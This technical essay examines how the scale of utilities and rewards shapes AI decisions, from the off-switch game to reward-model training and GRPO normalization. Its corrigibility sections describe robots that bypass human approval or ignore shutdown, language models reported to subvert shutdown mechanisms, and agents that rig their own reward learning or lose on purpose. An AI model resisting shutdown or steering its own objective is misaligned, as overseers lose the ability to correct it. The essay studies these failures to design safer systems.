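Newer methods let the designer choose how cautious the agent should be, between relying on the average and planning for the worst case. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can cross a tile of unknown reward or go round it. Averaged over the plausible reward functions, the expected return is 8.0 for crossing and 5.2 for going round. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each average, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

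Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's judgments. They show that several rules for combining reward models are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −b × log(average of exp(−r/b)).

The formula gives the average of the possible rewards r when b is very large, and the lowest when b is near zero. If r is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. One can picture an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty scaled by b.

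Multiplying all the candidates by the same positive number can change which response scores best under this formula, though not under the average. Suppose b is 1, and compare a response whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 with one whose reward is certainly 0.4. The uncertain response scores higher, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against 0.4. Doubling every reward doubles the means but quadruples the variance, so the uncertain response now scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the certain one 0.8. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the penalty that the training method already uses for moving away from the original model. That removes one free choice, but they note that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal.

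Other work sets the zero point or the scale of the reward inside the worst-case problem. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) first sets the average reward of the responses in the data to zero for each prompt, which makes the typical existing response the reference point. It then takes the lowest reward across an ensemble.

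Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation ρ with a proxy. They measure the correlation on the states and actions that an existing reference policy visits. They also give all the reward functions the same mean and the same standard deviation there, which amounts to a reference point plus the variance rule. The policy that does best in the worst case then maximizes

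ρ × E − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E²),

where E is the average standardized proxy reward and χ² measures how far the policy departs from the reference policy. At a correlation of 0.9, the second square root counts about half as much as the proxy reward. At 0.3, it counts more than three times as much.

Liu and colleagues point out that the choice of mean and standard deviation doesn't affect the best policy. But all the reward functions need to share them. If the mean were 0 but the standard deviation could be any positive number, a policy that is worse than the reference policy under some reward function would have an unlimited possible loss. A policy that is better under all of them would have a guaranteed gain of nearly zero, because the adversary could shrink the scale. The rule could then separate safe policies from unsafe ones, but it couldn't be used to identify the best safe policy.

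In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and glucose monitoring, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their method is trained to maximize worst-case return, so a second test, on the traffic and pandemic tasks, is more informative. They drew 1,000 reward functions at random from the permitted set, and their policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

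One could also replace the set of reward functions that fit someone's behaviour with the set's centre, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes. If the behaviour is optimal, however, the set contains every positive multiple of each of its members, so it is unbounded and has no centre until someone chooses a bound, which then sets the scale.

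### Acting when the choice is stable

A designer can work out how much the scale would have to change to alter the choice, instead of looking for a rule that works without any scale. In the three-plan example, C has the highest average at every scale from 0.8 to 3, so knowing that the scale lies in that range is enough to choose C.

Each plan's average changes linearly with k, so C's lead over a rival is smallest at one end of k's range, and we only need to compare them there. Against A, the worst scale for C is 0.8, where C averages 0.644 and A averages 0.6. Against B, it is 3, where C averages 1.26 and B averages 1.2. With more candidate utility functions, we set each one's scale to the low end of its range if it favors C over the rival and to the high end if it favors the rival, so each rival needs only one calculation.

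The range for k has to come from evidence or argument. In the earlier example with payments, k was 5 or 1, depending on what a dollar was worth to the user under candidate 2. A designer who thinks both values are possible has a range from 1 to 5, and the choice is then unstable, because B beats C when k is above 3.5. Using conventions instead of measurements can give results that differ just as much. Under the range rule, counting the disaster as an option moved the choice from C to A.

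Even when the best plan depends on the scale, choosing the wrong plan may lose little. For scales from 0.5 to 5, C falls short of the best plan by at most 0.18 in candidate 1's units, compared with 0.4 for B and 1.4 for A. In candidate 2's units, the maximum losses are 0.08 for C, 0.8 for B and 0.28 for A, so C has the smallest maximum loss in both units. When the plan with the smallest maximum loss differs between the units, the designer must again choose a scale.

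Even a scale chosen by convention can support a limited conclusion that holds at every scale. Aziz proves that if an option reaches a share α of the highest possible total on one scale, no other option can be more than 1/α times as good for everyone, even after rescaling. Plan D, with a utility of 0.6 under both candidates, reaches 86 percent of C's average, so no plan is more than 1.17 times as good as D under both candidates, whatever k is. The guarantee depends on where zero is. It also applies equally to plan A, so it can't be used to choose between A and D.

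### Leaving some options unranked

If no plan is best throughout the range, an assistant can decline to rank them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should be able to do this, for a reason that has nothing to do with scale. Philosophers have proved that some convincing principles about which populations are better can't all be true. In one such proof, by Gustaf Arrhenius, we start with a population of people who have excellent lives, and make three changes:

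1. We improve their lives slightly and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. We make everyone equal, at a level slightly above the people we added. This seems at least as good.
3. We make everyone slightly better off, which is clearly an improvement.

The final population should therefore be better than the first. But its members still have lives barely worth living, and many people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any such population. Any complete ranking has to violate one of these four judgments. Eckersley adds that learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because people's judgments conflict in the same way.

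A partial ranking can leave some of the comparisons open, and Eckersley proves that at least two must be open. If only one were open, the others would together imply the opposite of the judgment about it. He also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgments in such a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each judgment add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With Arrhenius's four judgments, at least one must have a 25 percent or greater probability of being violated.

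A missing scale is a further reason to leave options unranked. If k could be any positive number, the assistant can rank C above D, but can't rank A, B and C against each other. If k is between 0.8 and 3, it can also rank C above A and B. Only A and B remain unranked against each other, which doesn't matter while C is available.

Gaps in a ranking can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose k could be any positive number and the assistant treats unranked plans as interchangeable. It might give up C for A, and later A for D, because neither pair has a definite order. It would then have D, which is worse than C under both candidates. To prevent this, the assistant has to remember which plans it gave up and refuse any plan that is definitely worse than one of them.

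Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make powerful systems more tolerant. He conjectures, without proof, that an agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an uncertain one will do so only if they threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim seems doubtful for an agent that averages over its candidate objectives and expects to learn nothing more, because it would behave exactly as if it were certain of the average.

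When two options are unranked, Eckersley suggests that a system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to settle the question. He considers none of these ideal. For a system with probabilities, he proposes taking the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and asking for supervision otherwise. In the three-plan example, A is best with a probability of 0.6 and B with a probability of 0.4. With a margin of 0.1 the assistant chooses A, and with a margin of 0.3 it asks. It never chooses C, which is good under both candidates but best under neither.

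## How scale affects asking, deferring and influencing the evidence

An assistant that can question the user can learn more before it chooses a plan. But questions take up her time, so it has to judge whether an answer would be worth that time. This depends on how much the answer would improve its choice, averaged over the candidate utility functions. The average depends on how those functions are scaled.

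### The value of a question

The assistant calculates a question's value of information by averaging the expected utility of the best plan after each possible answer, then subtracting the expected utility of the best plan now. An answer that couldn't change the plan adds nothing to this value.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the value of information to choose questions for women considering prenatal tests. Its method starts with a probability distribution over utility functions that assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. It can estimate this distribution from earlier patients. It then finds the plan with the highest average utility and estimates how much utility the patient would lose, on average, by following it instead of the plan that is best under her true utility function. If the loss is below a set threshold,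 the method recommends the plan. Otherwise it selects the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with her answer and repeats.

Unlike an ordinary standard-gamble interview, this method moves between outcomes and uses only questions whose answers might change the plan. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, for any outcome, the most useful gamble to offer is one at which two plans tie, so the method has to compare only a limited number of questions.

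They tested it on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, in a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. The worst single loss was much larger, at 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

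These losses are fractions of the gap between a woman's best and worst outcomes. The stopping rule averages the losses over all the utility functions she might have, so it treats that gap as equally large under each function. If the gap were much larger under some functions, the method could stop too early.

In the example, plans A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.7 under candidate 1 (probability 0.6), and 0, k and 0.7k under candidate 2 (probability 0.4). Suppose a single question would reveal which candidate is right, but asking it would lower utility by one tenth of each candidate's range. The user would then get her favourite plan, so asking has a utility of 0.9 under candidate 1 and 0.9k under candidate 2. Asking therefore works like a fourth plan that is better than C under both candidates.

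If L is the loudness of candidate 2, plan A averages 1 − L, plan B averages L, and asking averages 0.9. The assistant therefore asks only when L is between 0.1 and 0.9, which corresponds to a k between 0.17 and 13.5. If the designer has set k at 20, L is 0.93 and the assistant carries out plan B without asking, although asking would have made the scale irrelevant. It does this even though it considers candidate 1 more likely, and B is the user's worst plan under candidate 1.

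A bad scale is less dangerous when asking a question lowers utility only slightly. If asking lowers utility by one hundredth of each utility function's range, the assistant asks whenever k is between about 0.015 and 148.

How much the user minds a question, compared with missing her favourite plan, is one of her preferences, so multiplying a candidate by k should also multiply the cost of a question under that candidate by k. Boutilier's 2002 paper subtracts a fixed cost for each question to keep the model simple. If the cost stayed at 0.1 under both candidates, the assistant would ask at every k above 0.25, because the cost becomes negligible next to candidate 2's range.

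Boutilier points out that looking only one question ahead can also stop a system from asking. Suppose k is 1 and the user's answers are free but correct only 60 percent of the time. One answer moves the loudness of candidate 2 from 0.4 to either 0.31 or 0.5. Plan C is best in both cases, so the question looks worthless. But if the errors are independent, two answers in favour of candidate 1 would lower the loudness to 0.23, making plan A best. Boutilier avoids this problem by treating the whole interview as one planning problem.

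### When a robot should wait for a human

In the off-switch game, described at the start, the robot proposes a plan and lets a human judge it. If U is the plan's utility to her, and switching off is worth 0, the payoffs are:

| Robot's move | She would stop the plan | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan worth U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

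Δ = average of π(U) × U − the larger of 0 and the average of U.

If she never makes a mistake, Δ is the smaller of the expected loss she would prevent and the expected gain she would allow. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. In the earlier example, where the plan is worth 10 with a probability of 80 percent and −30 with a probability of 20 percent, the expected loss is 6 and the expected gain is 8, so Δ is 6.

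This result holds at every scale. Suppose the 10 and the −30 come from two candidate utility functions, and we multiply the second function by k. Acting at once is then worth 8 − 6k, but waiting is worth 8 whatever k is, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad.

The scale matters again when the human can make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time under either candidate, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6k = 7.2 − 0.6k. The robot waits if k is between about 0.15 and 12. Below that range, it acts at once because the losses she might prevent are too small to justify waiting. Above it, the robot switches itself off because the expected harm from her wrongly allowing the plan outweighs the expected benefit of waiting.

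Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave formulas that cover any beliefs and any pattern of errors. The formulas imply that the robot does better to wait than to act when the expected losses the human would prevent exceed the expected gains she would block. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) observes that the game's equilibrium depends only on the order of preferences. That is true once the players know whether the plan is good and whether the human will judge it correctly. A robot that doesn't know has to weigh possible gains against possible losses, so it needs their sizes.

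### Noise and the unit of utility

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error with the Bradley–Terry formula, π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), so the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the example, with k at 1, acting at once is worth 2. Waiting is worth 5.6 when β is 0.1, so the robot waits, but only 1.6 when β is 0.01, so the robot acts. The robot switches from acting to waiting when β rises above about 0.016.

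If the designer had written the same utilities as 100 and −300 but kept β at 0.01, the robot would have waited. The size of the numbers does no harm if the designer estimates the utilities and β together from the same choices. The risk arises when β and the utilities come from different studies, or when the designer assumes a value for β.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the gain from waiting is

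Δ = variance of U × average slope of π − |mean of U| × probability that she overrides the robot,

where overriding means doing the opposite of the robot's best guess. The slope measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's utility. For a very noisy human, the slope is about β/4 and she overrides about half the time, so the robot waits only if β × variance is greater than 2 × |mean|. The beliefs in the example aren't normal, but they have a mean of 2 and a variance of 256, and the rule again gives a β of about 0.016.

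In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot first has to learn the human's utilities, for example from a cook's comparisons of risottos with different amounts of butter. If the comparisons contain no errors, the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from the robot's prior. If the cook makes errors, the paper assumes that the robot knows the noise level.

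A robot that is more uncertain about what people value defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't rely on making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot achieves most when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### Why deference can fail

A robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it learns. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5. If Rob also misheard 2 percent of Alice's answers,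 asking would be worth 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once, and Rob would book without asking.

Once the robot is certain of the utility function, it stops deferring to people if there is any chance they will make a mistake. That is the right behaviour if its certainty is justified, but people most need an off switch when it isn't.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the robot's model is wrong. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programming error makes the robot read the −50 as 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even if she orders it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her average result is negative whatever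 instructions she gives.

If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order, she can get an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot may find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct. He notes that a wrong prior causes similar failures. A wrong scale can too, because it distorts how much a candidate utility function influences the robot's decision, just as a wrong probability does.

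Neth adds that an AI system may not value information. The standard proof that free information never makes an agent worse off on average assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will do this. Agents that give special weight to bad outcomes may also avoid evidence because it could mislead them. A designer who adopts a worst-case rule may therefore weaken the system's incentive to ask.

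Deference also depends on the human being the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this condition alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

Even a perfectly rational human can lack information. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

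| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best strategy, the assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, although she makes no mistakes and they share payoffs. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange brief messages, can make the assistant defer less.

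### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Some researchers don't want shutdown to depend on this calculation. In a later paper on the same game, Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether the system obeys a shutdown instruction and uses the task only to break ties, in effect giving obedience an infinitely larger scale than the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a few separate utilities to guarantee that an agent accepts correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

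If obedience has an infinite scale relative to the task, no task can seem important enough to justify disobedience. But if the system also applies that scale to probabilities of obedience, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of disobeying outweighs any benefit from the task. The designer would have to choose a threshold below which differences in probability count as ties.

### Choosing what to learn

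So far the evidence has depended only on what the person wants. A system can also affect the evidence, for example by choosing whom to ask. It may then steer the evidence towards whichever candidate utility function has the largest numbers.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives a 50 percent probability to each of two goals, cakes and deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as 1 if it is the right goal. The agent already knows that its programmer, if asked, would tell it to value cakes. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If a cake counted as 4, the agent would ask, because it would then score 4, while baking a cake without asking would have an expected score of only 0.5 ×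 4 = 2.

An agent that knows it will be told that the right goal is cakes should already give that goal a probability of 1. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the expected future probability of any goal. The requirement must also hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing and only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier. Learning that the right goal is the harder one would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid finding out. The probability of cakes would still be 50 percent on average, so checking only that average would miss the problem.

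Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined these ideas precisely in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's observations help it discover. A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with.

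In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and will become a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child only discovers what they both think. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

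A process can be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or the other career, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice decides its career. Such processes can still go badly wrong. For example, an agent might be rewarded for winning at chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded for losing instead. White's victory is its goal half the time either way, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier.

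Suppose the banker reward function always gives 10 and the doctor one always gives 1. In the riggable case, the child asks its mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both functions, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get by asking its father. But under either function taken separately, asking the father gives 1 more, so the child knowingly gives up reward on every goal it might have.

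Multiplying the doctor function by 20 would make the child ask its father, for a reward of 20. Adding 19 to it would have the same effect, because the child's choice of parent affects which function it ends up with.

### What the relabelling theorem implies about scale

Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. The agent does this when, in some situation, its best policy is sure to give less reward than another policy under every reward function the agent might learn. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so an equal mix of two functions becomes an equal mix of their replacements.

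Besides changing the scale, a relabelling can add constants, exchange the banker and doctor functions, or replace both with unrelated ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a riggable agent already sacrifices reward, or that changing the multipliers alone would make it do so.

A designer also cannot make a riggable learning process unriggable just by choosing a better scale for two reward functions with different preferences. Rescaling them is a reversible relabelling, and a riggable process stays riggable under any such relabelling. At most, a new scale changes which way the agent steers the process.

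With three or more reward functions, rescaling can make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose asking the mother leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability, while asking the father always leads to an equal mix of the two. The expected reward function is the same either way, so the process isn't riggable, but doubling the rewards in the mix makes it so. Rescaling can't do this to an uninfluenceable process, because the definition of uninfluenceable involves only probabilities. But such a process still doesn't supply a scale for choosing between plans A, B and C.

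### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's problem on a small grid. The agent could walk to a parent, to money worth 10 under the banker reward function, or to a stethoscope worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. Because it had not asked, it still gave each reward function a probability of 50 percent and expected a reward of 4.9, but under the doctor function it got −0.1. If every number in the doctor function had been 20 times as large, the agent would have asked, because it would have expected 14 from asking and about 9 from not asking.

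When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money.

Their remedy is to define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy. They illustrate this with an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the corrected agent went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9.

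The remedy requires designers to decide much in advance, including the default policy and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. A designer who wants to correct the system later, perhaps because the scale turned out to be wrong, therefore has to give up some protection against rigging.

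## Where scale enters the training of language models

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's comparisons of responses. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The scale of the rewards affects the result at several points in this process, and a default setting often determines that scale.

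### The unit of a trained reward

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the standard training loss. For each comparison it is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(better) − r(worse))))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1, so the raters' noise sets the unit of reward. If raters pick the better of two responses 88 percent of the time, the fitted rewards differ by 2. A more careful team that picked it 98 percent of the time would produce a difference of about 4 for the same two responses.

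The scale is even less certain when each pair has only one comparison, as in most datasets. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss further by enlarging its scores. If the preferred response scores higher by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.127, and if it scores higher by 4, the loss is 0.018. The scores keep growing until training ends or a penalty on the network's weights offsets the gain. Two networks that rank every pair the same way can therefore have different scales because one trained for longer. If a developer averages their scores, the network with the larger scale has more influence on the result.

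Multiplying every reward by 2.5 leaves the same response ahead in every pair, so measuring accuracy on new comparisons can't reveal this problem. Measuring calibration can, because after the multiplication the model would predict 99 percent agreement on pairs where raters agree 88 percent of the time. *RewardUQ* measures such errors by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average with how often raters made the predicted choice. But good calibration shows only that the rewards are the right size relative to the raters' noise, and, as Whitfill and Slocum objected, that noise need not reflect how much a difference matters.

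### Reward size and the penalty for change

A reward model is reliable only for responses fairly similar to those it has seen. Developers therefore penalize the language model for moving away from its starting version. Training maximizes

average reward − α × KL,

where α is the penalty weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's responses. The best policy gives response y the probability

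new(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, prove a version for responses written in several steps.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward for one is higher by 1. With α at 1, training raises the probability of the higher-reward response to 73 percent. If the gap is 5 instead, training raises it to 99 percent. Multiplying α by 5 would bring it back to 73 percent, because only r/α matters. Scale therefore affects the trained model's behaviour even when there is a single reward function, known with certainty.

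The last column of the table shows a more worrying case, in which the reward model overrates a flawed response that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts.

| Reward gap | α | Favoured response, starting at 50% | Overrated response, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.995% | 96% |
| 5 | 5 | 73% | 0.3% |

If the rewards are too large relative to α, formerly rare responses become common, and people like the results less even as the measured reward rises. If the rewards are too small, the model hardly changes. A developer who adjusts α until the responses look right corrects for the scale without measuring it. The problem returns if she later switches to a reward model that gives larger rewards and keeps the old α.

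Direct preference optimization uses the same formula in reverse. It treats α × log(new probability / starting probability) as the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. To fit a pair on which raters agree 88 percent of the time, the two responses' rewards must differ by 2. With α at 1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by e², or about 7. With α at 0.1, it multiplies them by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In a long response, a factor this large can come from many small changes to the probabilities of individual words, but it is still a much larger departure from the starting model than with α at 1.

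### Standardizing rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, rescales rewards. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

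This is the variance rule, with the sampled responses to one prompt as the set of options. Because the method sets a new scale for every prompt, it makes every decision equally important, a fault that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found in narrow rules. Two responses with rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and 1, and so do two responses with rewards of 0.70 and 0.71. If the reward model's random errors are around 0.01, the update from the second pair is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

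Standardization also changes the penalty. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying α by s, because

r/s − α × KL = (r − αs × KL)/s.

The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original rewards, on the prompts where the responses differ least. (Kim and colleagues write the new weight as α divided by s, which reverses the effect.)

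When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation depends only on the share of correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the resulting difficulty bias, and a practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), illustrates it with a group split seven to one. If seven of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the wrong answer's advantage is −2.6. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation triples the signal from the nearly solved prompt but only doubles it for the evenly split one.

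*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a small improvement counts in proportion to

1 / √(p(1 − p)).

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the weight of an improvement by 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and by about 10 at 99 percent or 1 percent. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so an improvement of one percentage point counts the same at every success rate. It also removes the bias from dividing each response's contribution by its length, which gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per word than a short one.

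Experiments have given conflicting results on how much the difficulty bias matters. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two short runs with a one-billion-parameter model, against 52.6 percent for the standard method. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for a separate scale for each prompt, which beat a single scale for all prompts by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. With eight answers per prompt, many groups early in training were entirely right or entirely wrong, so they had no effect under either method.

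All these tests used problems with checkable answers, where solving one is usually worth about as much as solving another. On such problems, changing the weights mainly changes the order in which the model learns. When prompts differ in importance, the weights also affect what the model learns to do best. A developer can look for the problem by recording each prompt's standard deviation and checking whether the largest updates come from prompts where the responses barely differ.

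### Combining several rewards

Developers often give separate rewards for correctness, format and length. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up and standardize the total, which gives the advantage used in training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the largest variance then dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

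In one experiment, researchers trained several language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a version of Llama raised its average readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output written in English received a readability score of 0.99. A separate AI judge, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model to the original only 36 percent of the time.

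MO-GRPO standardizes each reward separately before adding them. This gives uncorrelated rewards the same correlation with the advantage, and multiplying any reward by a positive number no longer changes the advantage. The judge preferred the resulting Llama model to the original 69 percent of the time. It preferred the model trained with Dr. GRPO only 43 percent of the time, since Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so doesn't put the rewards on a common scale.

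Adding rewards before standardizing them can also discard information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tests, each worth 1 point, and two responses to each prompt. The responses total 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another. Standardizing the totals gives the same advantages on both prompts, although the better response passed one test in the first case and two in the second. Standardizing each test's scores separately and then adding them makes the advantages twice as large on the second prompt. GDPO does this and then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

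A related failure occurs when two rewards conflict. Suppose one reward gives two responses 0 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 0.01, so the totals are 1 and 1.01. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that the standard deviation of such totals can be close to zero, so dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large advantage. In this example, standardizing each reward separately before adding them gives both responses an advantage of zero.

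Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. GRPO without the division matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format, as one might expect when the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. On a mathematics competition benchmark, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. *Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar pattern with different rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was scaled separately, but peaked early and then gradually fell when the rewards were added before scaling.

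Separate standardization is still a convention, and it can override a scale that the developer chose on purpose. Suppose two tests are worth 1 point each, and four responses score (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the second. The first three responses each total 1 point. After separate standardization, their advantages are 0.73, 0.42 and 0.42, because fewer responses passed the first test. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, treats such differences as useful information about trade-offs. But if the developer meant the two tests to be equally valuable, the first response isn't better than the second.

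The relative weight of the rewards also changes as the model learns. When half the responses in a group have the right format, the standard deviation of the format reward is 0.5, and dividing by it makes a point for format count as 2. When seven of eight have the right format, a point counts as about 3. The importance of format relative to correctness depends on how often the model currently gets each right, which need not reflect what users want.

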